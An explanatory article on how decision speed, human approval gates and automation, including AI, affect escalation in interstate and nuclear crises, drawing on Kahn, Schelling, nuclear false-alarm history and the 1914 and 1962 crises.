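# Decision speed, human approval and escalation in crises involving automated AI systems

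## What crises, escalation and approval gates are

When a government notices a threat, staff check the report, advisers argue about what it means, and someone with the authority decides whether to act. This takes time, and time may be short in a confrontation between states. Automated systems, including those that use artificial intelligence (AI), can do parts of this work much faster than people can. People disagree about whether that makes a confrontation more or less dangerous. A similar question arises at the companies that build the most advanced AI models, where people may have to decide under pressure whether to release, restrict or switch off a system.

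### Crisis and escalation

A crisis is a confrontation in which the parties see a serious threat, a raised chance of force or comparable harm, and limited time to respond. This adapts an established definition from *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007), a dataset of crises between states. Under that definition, a state is in a foreign policy crisis when its highest decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. These criteria concern what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly thinks it has ten minutes to respond is still in a crisis. The words "or comparable harm" extend the term to cases where nobody expects shooting, such as an AI developer losing control of a system.

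*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues at the research organisation RAND Corporation, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one party regards as significant. It treats a step as escalatory when at least one party sees it as crossing a threshold. Flying more sorties every week may therefore not be escalation if both sides see only more of the same, while firing a single missile of a new type can be.

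Escalation comes in three kinds, which differ in what the acting side intended. In deliberate escalation, a party knowingly crosses a threshold. For example, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British war economy, and the United States entered the war far sooner than Germany had anticipated.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles to attack an air-defence target simply because the missiles suited the job. Nobody had yet used cruise missiles in that conflict, and Serb leaders saw the attack as a major escalation.

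Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction, a navigation error or an unauthorised shot. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force retaliated the following night with a deliberate raid on Berlin, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the bombing campaign against British cities.

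Morgan and colleagues argue that each kind of escalation needs a different remedy. Threats can deter a government that is considering deliberate escalation. They do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because a government that does not know it has a choice to make needs information first. Accidents call for training, discipline and more reliable equipment. These remedies can conflict, since a measure that reassures an opponent may also suggest a reluctance to fight and so invite deliberate escalation. Delay can give a government time to discover a misreading or a malfunction, but its effect on a government that understands the situation and still means to escalate is much less clear.

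Unintended escalation does not often lead to war. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation. If that is right, policymakers approved most wars, and a requirement for approval did not by itself prevent them.

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the wider term "strategic stability" and points out that it does not rule out war. In a stable situation, a state may still choose to fight over a core interest, but it does not fear that it will lose the chance if it waits.

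### Kahn's ladder

The best-known model of escalation is the 44-rung ladder that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, published in 1965. It runs from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a nation fires its entire arsenal, according to a review of his book in The Harvard Crimson (1965). Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon* places "Large Conventional War" at rung 12 and "Barely Nuclear War" at rung 15, and quotes the historian Lawrence Freedman's count of almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons from rung 15 upward.

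The rungs of Kahn's escalation ladder fall into seven groups. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), he meant them as an aid to thinking, not as a template for every crisis. He wrote that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war and that none is inevitable, in a passage reprinted by the Hudson Institute, a think tank.

The main weakness of the ladder is that two opponents may not be on the same one. Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Escalation* that using the ladder means assuming both states see the same rungs, put them in the same order and agree on where they currently stand. These assumptions failed badly in the Korean War. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove the North Korean army back and advanced into the north. American officials considered the possibility that China would intervene and dismissed it. Beijing had tried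 to communicate its intention, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Historians, though under no time pressure, long assumed that the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, had provoked the intervention. Later work with Chinese records, which Morgan and colleagues cite, suggests that China's threshold was the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas and much further south.

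Kahn knew about some of these problems. His 1965 book *On Escalation* has a chapter called "Defects of The Escalation-Ladder Metaphor", and he also sketched a hypothetical Soviet ladder that differed from the American one. Morgan and colleagues separately object that climbing a ladder takes effort, whereas states can escalate without meaning to. They prefer the image of a treacherous mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom. De-escalating means getting back up the slope, which is hard partly because not losing becomes a goal in itself once a crisis has started, as *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), observes.

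### Four steps and the time they leave

A response to a threat has four steps: detect the threat, assess what it is, authorise a response, and act. The time needed is the sum of the four. The time available is how long the decision-maker has, counting from the moment the threat appears, before events force the choice or take it away. Spare time is the difference:

spare time = time available − (detect + assess + authorise + act)

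With spare time, people can check again, ask the other side for an explanation, or wait. When spare time is negative, they skip a step, act on worse information or miss the chance to act. The calculation is a simplification because steps can overlap, as when a crew readies a missile while the minister is still on the telephone, but it is good enough to show how the time is spent.

Suppose a drone crosses a border and heads for an air base 15 minutes away. (The figures here are illustrative.) A radar crew needs two minutes to notice it. Officers spend six minutes working out whose it is, whether it carries a weapon and whether it has strayed off course. The duty commander takes four minutes to reach a superior who has the authority to order a shoot-down, and the missile crew needs one more minute. The whole response takes 13 minutes, which leaves two minutes before the drone reaches the base.

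If software does the assessment in one minute, spare time rises to seven minutes, even though the radar and the telephone call are no faster. If the software is also allowed to order the shot, authorisation takes almost no time and spare time rises to eleven minutes.

| Minutes | People do every step | Software assesses, a person approves | Software assesses and orders the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
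| Detect | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Assess | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Authorise | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Act | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Time needed | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Spare time (of 15) | 2 | 7 | 11 |

The last column shows the most spare time, but spare time only helps if somebody uses it. A commander with seven minutes to spare can call the neighbouring state and ask whether it has lost a drone. A system that fires as soon as it has classified the target brings the drone down in the fourth minute and leaves the other eleven unused. Automation can therefore add or remove time for thought, depending on which step it shortens and how the organisation uses the time saved. If both sides automate the last two steps, they risk a flash war, a hypothesised conflict in which automated systems escalate against each other before people can intervene.

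Nuclear forces have long automated one step and left the rest unchanged. In the United States, according to Horowitz, a human had to activate the Emergency Action Message system, which then automatically delivered the launch order to commanders in the field. This speeds up action and leaves authorisation with a person. The Soviet Perimeter system went further. By most accounts, it would pass launch authority down to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

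Real border incidents can also continue after the shoot-down. On 10 February 2018, Israel destroyed an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. According to The Forge, an Australian defence website, Israel then struck the airbase that had launched the drone, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus until Russian intervention calmed the situation. Each of these moves had its own four steps, so saving a few minutes on the drone would not have determined how long the later decisions took.

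### People in, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of detecting, deciding and acting, and the usual labels describe a person's role in it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts under rules people wrote beforehand, and nobody can approve or stop the individual action.

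In practice, being in the loop differs from being on it when the human does not respond. If a system loses contact with the duty commander, it holds fire if it needs approval to shoot, but fires if it needs only the absence of a veto. How much control a supervisor on the loop has also depends on the time available to intervene. Five minutes to press a stop button allows a veto, but two seconds effectively leaves the supervisor out of the loop.

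Official commitments do not always specify whether a human must be in the loop or on it. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, describes a 2012 Pentagon directive that requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow humans "appropriate" oversight of the use of force, which permits either. The language on nuclear weapons is firmer. According to Horowitz, four nuclear powers (the United States, China, Britain and France) have publicly promised to keep AI out of the most important nuclear decisions. If read narrowly, this commitment covers the authorisation step and leaves detection and assessment open to automation.

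### Approval gates

An approval gate is a point in a process where nothing further happens until a named person or body agrees. In a military chain of command, gates are set at different levels. Rules of engagement set out what a pilot or a ship's captain may do on their own authority. They must request approval for anything beyond that, and requests for more serious acts tend to go higher up the chain. Commanders can also move a gate to a lower level through pre-delegation, which means authorizing subordinates or a system in advance to use force under stated conditions.

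An AI developer (a company or laboratory that trains advanced AI models) can set similar gates before a large training run, before a model gets access to the internet or the company's own code, or before release to customers. The named body might be a safety committee, an executive or the board. The same four steps apply. Monitoring software flags odd behaviour, staff work out what it is, someone with authority orders a restriction, and engineers carry it out.

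The effect of a slow approval depends on which action the gate holds back. If a developer needs a signature to release a model, a delay postpones the release, but if its engineers need one to shut down a system that is already doing damage, a delay lets the damage continue. The commander watching the drone faces both effects, because waiting spares a harmless stray but also lets an armed drone get closer.

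Two opposed claims about delay follow from this. One is that delay gives people time to correct mistakes, since a false alarm may come to light or a leader may reconsider. According to The Forge, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike in 2019 after Iran destroyed a US surveillance drone, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due because he was concerned about escalation and proportionality. Nobody can say what the strike would have led to, but he could cancel it only because there was an interval between the order and the strike.

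The other claim is that delay gives an opponent an opening. Sacks describes a strand of Chinese military strategy that stresses seizing the initiative, often through rapid escalation, before an adversary can respond. An opponent who fights that way relies on the minutes spent waiting for approval. Delay helps only if there is an error that more time would reveal and someone is looking for it, and it does harm only if an opponent is ready to move and gains by moving before the answer comes. The people waiting for approval may not know which situation they are in.

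## How time to check stops a false alarm

Nuclear early warning offers some of the clearest examples of delay preventing a disaster. Possible alarms are common, staff follow set procedures for checking them, and analysts have published estimates of how many minutes each step takes. By these estimates, a leader might have little time left after those steps.

### The warning timeline

In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) timed the American warning system step by step. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from the Soviet Union would have taken 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) fired from near the American coast 9 to 12 minutes.

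Satellites pick up the heat of the rocket motor first. They send a quick report within 30 seconds and a fuller one, with the launch point and direction, about 90 seconds later. The system takes another half minute to label the launch a threat or no threat. It then takes three to seven minutes for a ground radar to find the missile. Waiting for the radar helps catch false alarms because radar and heat sensors work on different physical principles, so a reflection of the sun that triggers a false satellite warning should not show up on radar. Requiring both is called "dual phenomenology". Finally, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, takes about 30 seconds to state high or low confidence that an attack is under way.

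Officers hold up to three conferences while this goes on. Any of four command posts can call a missile display conference, where duty officers examine the data. If the ground stations confirm what the displays show, NORAD's commander calls a threat assessment conference, which adds senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only a high-confidence assessment leads to a missile attack conference with the president. The alarm itself needs approval at each conference, and it goes no higher unless the participants think it looks real.

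| Minutes after launch | ICBM (30-minute flight) | SLBM (12-minute flight) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite reports complete | 2 | 2 |
| System labels it threat or no threat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Radar confirms | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| NORAD states its confidence | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Last moment to order a launch | 27 | 9 |
| Minutes left for the president | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |

These figures assume that the forces need three minutes to carry out a launch order. Marsh calculates that if they need six, the president has 14 to 18 minutes against an ICBM and none against an SLBM. NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, says the president would have "at most twelve minutes" even in a Russian ICBM attack, after crews have identified the attack and commanders have explained the options.

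### Launch on warning sets the deadline

A government has a "last moment to order a launch" only if it wants its missiles in the air before the enemy's missiles land. This posture, called launch on warning, allows nuclear retaliation once sensors detect an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) reported that hundreds of American and Russian weapons were ready to launch this way.

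A government that is prepared to absorb an attack before responding can let the deadline pass, and if the alarm is false, nothing explodes. This requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, which usually means having submarines at sea. Even then, a president may feel pressed to act. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a research organisation, points out that if the president dies before giving an order, getting one from a successor will be very difficult. But nobody can recall a missile after launch, which is a reason to wait.

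Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, compare two rules for when a warning is enough to put the launch decision to a leader. The looser rule requires a warning from either satellites or radars, while the stricter one, which they call "launch under attack", requires warnings from both. The stricter rule catches more false alarms but leaves less time to decide. For the United States facing an ICBM attack, their central estimate of that time is about 20 minutes under the looser rule and 15 under the stricter one.

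They assume that both countries apply the stricter rule in calm periods and the looser one in a crisis. Outsiders cannot be sure of this, and defence planners may want to keep them unsure. If the assumption is right, a government in a crisis gains about five minutes to decide by giving up the check most likely to expose a mistake.

Tension can also weaken the check. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, as saying that NORAD in effect gave strategic intelligence the same weight as satellites or radar, and that positive signs from any two of the three justified high confidence. A general expectation of war could therefore count as the second sign when only one sensor had detected an attack. In a crisis, NORAD might even have treated a broken sensor as a sign of attack, assuming that saboteurs had disabled it.

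### A race between checking and the deadline

A simple model shows what the minutes are worth. Suppose staff take m minutes on average to resolve a false alarm, and resolution times follow an exponential distribution. The chance that the alarm is still unresolved at a deadline of T minutes is then:

P(unresolved at T) = e^(−T/m)

| Average time to resolve | Deadline 3 minutes | Deadline 10 minutes | Deadline 20 minutes |
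|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 47% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 2 minutes | 22% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

A leader facing an unresolved alarm has to decide whether to launch without knowing if the attack is real, and can still choose to wait.

The risk also depends on how many alarms arrive. Between 1977 and 1983, NORAD held 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year, an average of about 12 a month. If each of those 12 concerned a false alarm with a ten-minute deadline and took four minutes on average to resolve, there would be a 64% chance each month that at least one outlasted the deadline. Halving the average to two minutes, perhaps with AI, would cut this to 8%. Faster checking helps less when the deadline is short. With a three-minute deadline, the same improvement would only lower the chance from near certainty to 95%.

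The exponential assumption is probably too optimistic. It implies that an alarm still unresolved after ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as one that has just appeared. Alarms that last that long are presumably harder to resolve. Suppose nine in ten alarms take an average of two minutes to resolve and the rest average 22. The overall average is still four minutes, but 4% of alarms remain unresolved after 20 minutes, about six times the figure in the table. Barrett and colleagues, who use the exponential formula with an average of one to six minutes, acknowledge that it rests more on mathematical reasoning than on data.

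### Estimates of a mistaken launch

Two published models apply this kind of reasoning to the superpowers, and their results look very different. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, put the chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack at about 50% in a lengthy crisis. Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance of a mistaken launch at about 2% a year. They use "inadvertent nuclear war" to mean a deliberate launch by a government that wrongly believes it is under attack, which differs from inadvertent escalation as defined earlier.

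| | Wallace and colleagues | Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One lengthy crisis | An average year, calm or crisis |
| Sensors required | Launch on warning assumed | Two families in calm, one in crisis |
| Chance of a crisis | Taken as given | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% |
| Leader's decision | Not estimated | Estimated, with almost no data |
| Result | About 50% chance of a severe enough alarm | Launch: mean 2% a year, median 0.9% |

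Most of the gap comes from what each model measures. The 50% figure applies once a long crisis has begun and both sides have adopted launch on warning, and it covers only the chance of a false alarm. The 2% figure also accounts for the chance that no crisis happens or that a leader declines to launch.

The 50% figure also depends on what counts as a false alarm. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every missile display conference and for assuming automatic retaliation if an alarm lasted past the deadline. NORAD held many of these conferences for test launches or changes to its sensors, and staff usually settled them without involving anyone senior. Marsh counted only displays that wrongly showed missiles heading for territory under US protection, and found six between 1978 and 1980. This is a serious objection to the frequency in the model, though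 staff might take weaker signals more seriously in a crisis. Marsh concluded that accidental nuclear war was "not very probable" under the two-sensor rule and significantly more likely under launch on warning.

Barrett and colleagues' estimate has a different weakness in how it treats the leader's decision. They knew of only one case in which a false alarm led a leader to consider launching at once, and that leader did not launch. From this case, their statistical method gives an average launch probability of one in three during calm periods. They had no cases from crises, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which averages one in two. If leaders would almost never launch on a warning alone, the total risk is much lower than they estimated. The 90% range of their main result is 0.02% to 7% a year, and 37 years without a mistaken launch rule out only average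 risks above about 8% a year.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one country credibly kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, the median annual risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.5%, and if both did so it would fall to 0.3%. The alarms and the speed of checking stay the same in this comparison, so the whole reduction comes from a later deadline. This suggests that the benefit of more time could be large, but it is not independent evidence that time helps, because the model assumes that more time resolves more alarms.

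### What stopped the known alarms

In November 1979, software simulating a Soviet missile attack entered NORAD's live warning system, according to the Arms Control Association. The alert lasted about six minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced displays of incoming missiles. Both errors arose in the computers, not in the satellites or radars, so staff could expose them by checking with the sensor sites. These are the best examples of a second source of information stopping an alarm, and staff needed only enough time to consult it.

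**Stanislav Petrov, 1983.** On 26 September, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that a small number of American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later explained, "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He decided without confirmation, and recalled that 23 minutes passed before he could be sure he was right. High East-West tension that autumn did not make his decision any easier.

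Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate his role, because superiors and other sensors would still have provided checks between his report and a launch. His reasoning would also have failed against a small surprise strike on Soviet leaders and command posts.

On 25 January 1995, a large weather rocket launched off the coast of Norway looked to Russian radar crews like the start of an American attack, possibly a missile from a submarine. The alarm reached Russia's leaders, and the launch probability described above is based on this case alone. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, Russia has effectively no time to decide when the threat comes from a submarine. Russian leaders nevertheless held fire while the rocket flew on and its path became clear. Time and restraint both mattered, though nobody can say how much each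 contributed, and the calm relations of 1995 made restraint easier.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile was real, so a second sensor would only have confirmed it. According to Pakistan's military, it came down about seven minutes after air-defence staff first tracked it. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later, too late to inform any decision made during the flight, and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan only protested and demanded an investigation. The harmless landing and the absence of a wider crisis probably did more to prevent retaliation than any check.

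Checking a warning can itself cause alarm if forces prepare for war at the same time, so extra time is safest when the other side cannot see what a government is doing with it. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, describes how one side raises its readiness while it verifies a warning, the other side notices and responds, and the response seems to confirm the warning. This was a practical risk because an American threat assessment conference could order bombers to prepare for take-off.

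All this evidence has a selection problem. The record contains only alarms that did not lead to nuclear war, so it cannot show how often checks fail and may make the system look too safe. It also makes whatever happened just before each alarm ended look like the thing that prevented war. Many incidents are probably missing because the people involved wanted to avoid blame, and NORAD stopped publishing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collected 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but analysts dispute how close many of them came, and the most dramatic retellings make the system look too dangerous.

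### Whether faster detection buys time to think

Faster missiles leave less time between launch and impact, but Horowitz argues that AI could "buy back time" for the person deciding by recognising a launch sooner. A leader with more time can reason carefully instead of reacting on instinct, and is less likely to strike in response to a false warning. Marsh made the same point about faster data processing in 1985.

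*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also look for odd sensor readings that suggest a fault. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear policy, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that keeping AI out of the whole nuclear command system would be "profoundly wrong". He wants AI used in early warning, but wants the president to keep the launch decision.

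Marsh's timeline suggests that perfect software could save at most about three minutes, because satellite reporting takes two minutes and labelling the launch and stating confidence take half a minute each. Software could not remove the three-to-seven-minute wait for radar, which depends largely on the missile's path. Saving three minutes makes little difference for an ICBM, but for a submarine-launched missile it could raise the president's time from three minutes to six, which in the simple model cuts the chance of an unresolved alarm from 47% to 22%.

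The software also has to be accurate. Developers have no large set of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so Horowitz expects them to use simulated ones, which makes errors more likely. An adversary might also deceive it. If it raises more false alarms, part of the benefit disappears. Operators might also leave the extra minutes unused because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Conversely, an operator who distrusts a good system may ignore it when it correctly reports that there is no attack.

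The main reply to Horowitz's argument is that governments may use the time AI saves to adopt a faster posture. In the simple model, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline depends only on the ratio of the deadline, T, to the average resolution time, m. If AI halves the average resolution time from four minutes to two and the deadline shrinks from ten minutes to five, that chance is still 8%. A worse case is a country that currently plans to absorb an attack because its warning comes too late to act on. Better detection might let it adopt launch on warning, which would create a deadline where none existed.

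Horowitz warns that fear of losing a fast conventional war could push states towards launch on warning or pre-delegation. He thinks much depends on how confident a state is that its forces would survive a first strike. The United States has good reason for confidence and can use the extra minutes for checking. He expects states that feel more vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. He also says the evidence to test any of this does not yet exist.

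## How short decision times create pressure to strike first

A false alarm may lead a government to act on a threat that does not exist. Short decision times can also start a war when every sensor works properly, if each side thinks the other may attack and that whoever strikes first will suffer less.

The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but either may shoot because he fears that the other, equally afraid, is about to shoot first.

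### The threshold for striking first

Suppose a government must choose between striking and waiting. Striking costs it F, whatever the other side was planning. Waiting costs nothing if the other side stays at peace and S if it attacks. If p is the chance that the other side is about to attack, then:

expected cost of striking = F

expected cost of waiting = p × S

Striking is cheaper when p × S is greater than F, so the government strikes when:

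p > F/S

With F = 40 and S = 100, the threshold is 40%. If faster weapons can destroy more of the government's forces before it responds, S might rise to 200, which would lower the threshold to 20%. A government that puts the chance of attack at 30% would wait in the first situation but strike in the second, even though its opponent is no more hostile.

This is a special case of a formula that Schelling gives in a footnote, which compares the loss from attacking by mistake with the loss from waiting by mistake. Here those losses are 40 and 60 (100 minus 40), and odds of 40 to 60 equal a 40% chance.

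Second-strike forces raise the threshold. If more of the government's missiles would survive an attack, S might fall to 50, and the threshold would be 80%. If S falls to 40, being struck first is no worse than striking first, and the government has no reason to hurry. The opponent's surviving missiles also raise the threshold, because they increase F. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article for Air Force Magazine, Schelling argued for forces that could survive an attack and did not have to be launched at the first alarm.

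A government can gain by limiting its own ability to surprise an opponent. In one of Schelling's examples, peace is worth 1 and a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, so striking first is better only if the chance of being attacked is above 50%. If surprise works only 40% of the time, that threshold rises to 80%. Schelling concludes that a government may benefit from improving its opponent's warning system at its own expense. He compares this to two business partners who distrust each other and each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, he argues, the other should buy it.

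### What a delay is worth

The threshold applies when the government must decide now. With more time, it could revise p, its estimate of the chance of attack, before deciding. Suppose p is 50%, F = 40 and S = 100. If the government must decide now, it strikes, because the expected loss from waiting is 50, compared with 40 from striking.

Suppose the government can spend an hour looking for preparations, such as crews fuelling missiles. If an attack is coming, the government finds signs 90% of the time. If no attack is coming, it still finds misleading signs 20% of the time. When it finds signs, the chance of attack rises to 82% and the government strikes. When it finds none, the chance falls to 11% and the government waits. The expected loss from checking first is 27, compared with 40 for striking at once.

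A real attack could arrive before the hour-long check ends. If r is the chance that it does, the expected cost becomes 27 + 27r, and checking is worthwhile only while r is below about 48%. With S = 200, the expected cost is 32 + 72r, and the limit falls to about 11%.

| | S = 100 | S = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for striking | 40% | 20% |
| Expected cost of striking at once | 40 | 40 |
| Expected cost of waiting without a check | 50 | 100 |
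| Expected cost of checking first, if no attack arrives meanwhile | 27 | 32 |
| Highest r at which checking is worthwhile | 48% | 11% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show that faster weapons can lead a government to strike at a lower estimate of danger and can make it riskier to take time to check that estimate.

### When fear feeds on itself

Schelling found that fear of attack does not multiply just because each side also fears the other's fear, provided both sides calculate carefully and know the basic chance that the other will attack for no good reason, for example through error or irrationality. If that chance is high enough to make one side strike, both do. Otherwise neither has a reason to strike, and both know it. In his example, peace is stable if the chance is 20% on each side, but both sides attack if it is 80%. He notes that even at 80% a binding agreement could save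 them, if something forced them to postpone their moves long enough to reach one.

Each side's fear of attack can increase the other's if people shoot out of nervousness. Warning systems can have the same effect. A system can misclassify a seagull as an attacking plane or an attacking plane as a seagull, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error usually increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will require less evidence before retaliating. That makes a mistaken attack more likely, which gives its opponent a reason to require less evidence too.

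Suppose, as a simple illustration, that each side's chance of attacking equals 5% plus 0.8 times its estimate of the other side's chance of attacking. Both start at 5%, rise to 9% after one round and about 12% after two, and level off at 25%. They pass a threshold of 20% in the seventh round but never reach one of 40%. If each round requires a cabinet meeting, seven rounds might take a week, and someone may notice what is happening and contact the other side. Automated warning systems could go through seven rounds in minutes.

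The outcome depends heavily on how strongly each side reacts. If the multiplier is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the chances level off at 10% and pass neither threshold. If it is 1 or more, the chances keep rising until somebody attacks. Nobody has measured this multiplier for real governments.

### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the standard example of pressure to move first. After a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary took until 23 July to send Serbia an ultimatum, which allowed 48 hours for an answer. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. The next day Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising, and it declared war on Russia on 1 August.

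In 1914, mobilisation meant calling up reservists and moving them to the border by rail, on timetables that staff officers had prepared years in advance. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia, which mobilised more slowly, was ready to fight. Each day of Russian mobilisation therefore made waiting more dangerous for Germany. When the Kaiser asked on 1 August to send the army only against Russia, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that it was impossible to change the plan.

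Beliefs about weapons added to this pressure. Van Evera (1984) describes how Europeans increasingly expected attackers to have the advantage and wars to be short, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders. The threshold depends on what leaders believe F and S to be, so a mistaken belief can lower it as much as a real weapon can.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputes the claim that mobilisation timetables forced the war. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990–91), he argues that Russian leaders understood that general mobilisation would probably mean war with Germany, and ordered it because they had already concluded that war was coming. The Tsar also had time to reconsider. He approved general mobilisation on 29 July, withdrew the order that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and restored it the next day after his foreign minister persuaded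 him to.

In Trachtenberg's account, the advantage of mobilising early counted for so much mainly because Russian leaders thought war was likely, which corresponds to a high p in the threshold. This weakens the idea that leaders lost control to railway schedules. The schedules may still have done harm, though, because fear of falling behind may have cut diplomacy short.

The great powers had also managed earlier Balkan crises without a general war, as the moderator notes in *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), a discussion among historians. Armies had mobilisation plans in those crises too, so the plans alone cannot explain the war. The argument over 1914 has continued, including in H-Diplo/ISSF's *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum with an article by Trachtenberg.

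### October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual example of a crisis in which leaders had time to deliberate. President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. He and his advisers discussed what to do for six days before he announced a naval blockade. Many of them had favoured an air strike at first. Kennedy later said that they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had been forced to act in the first 24 hours.

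Kennedy and his advisers had six days to deliberate largely because they kept their discovery of the missiles secret. Soviet leaders did not know they had anything to react to, so the deliberations did not set off the cycle of mutual fear that Schelling described. But Soviet crews kept working on the missiles during the delay. If Kennedy had eventually ordered an attack, he would have faced more missiles ready to fire than on the first day.

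The political scientist Ole Holsti studied time pressure in both crises. For *The 1914 Case* (1965), he and his colleagues coded thousands of statements in documents European leaders wrote during the summer of 1914. Leaders mentioned time pressure more often as the crisis worsened. They also tended to think their own side had few options and their opponents had more. This matters for reciprocal fear because a government that thinks only its opponent is free to stop will wait for it to do so.

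In *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972), Holsti compared the 1914 crisis with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy and his advisers worked to gain time, considered several options and tried to leave Khrushchev time to respond. The comparison only weakly supports the idea that slower deliberation helps, because it covers just two crises, which also differed in the number of countries involved and in the presence of nuclear weapons. Holsti also had private government documents for 1914, but the recordings of Kennedy's meetings were still secret, so for 1962 he had to rely more on public statements and participants' memories.

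The International Crisis Behavior dataset covers hundreds of crises, but it includes a case only if leaders perceived a finite time to respond. It therefore has no comparison group of similar confrontations without time pressure. The dataset records how long each state took to make its main response, but that is a poor measure of how long it had to respond. A state may respond in one day because it faces a deadline or because its leaders have already made up their minds.

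### How often states strike first

A preemptive war responds to an attack that seems imminent, while a preventive war responds to a more distant danger, such as a rival that is growing stronger. Short decision times matter mainly for preemptive wars, and these are rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counts only three in the past century, according to Carnegie Council, an organisation that works on ethics in international affairs. They are the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967.

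Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, finds many more cases because he counts preemptive and preventive wars together. He examined 79 wars between 1816 and 1997, each with more than 1,000 battle casualties. Using existing datasets that label states as satisfied with the status quo or keen to change it, he classed a war as preemptive or preventive when a satisfied state attacked one that wanted change. Depending on the coding rules, 19% to 33% of the wars qualify, with a best estimate of 29%, or about 23 wars.

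The datasets do not record how imminent each threat was, so Lindley cannot separate the preemptive wars from the preventive ones. If Reiter's count is right, most of the 23 were probably preventive. Lindley also found that the states that started these wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked. This fits the idea that vulnerable states feel more pressure to act early, though the finding depends on outside researchers correctly judging who wanted to change the status quo.

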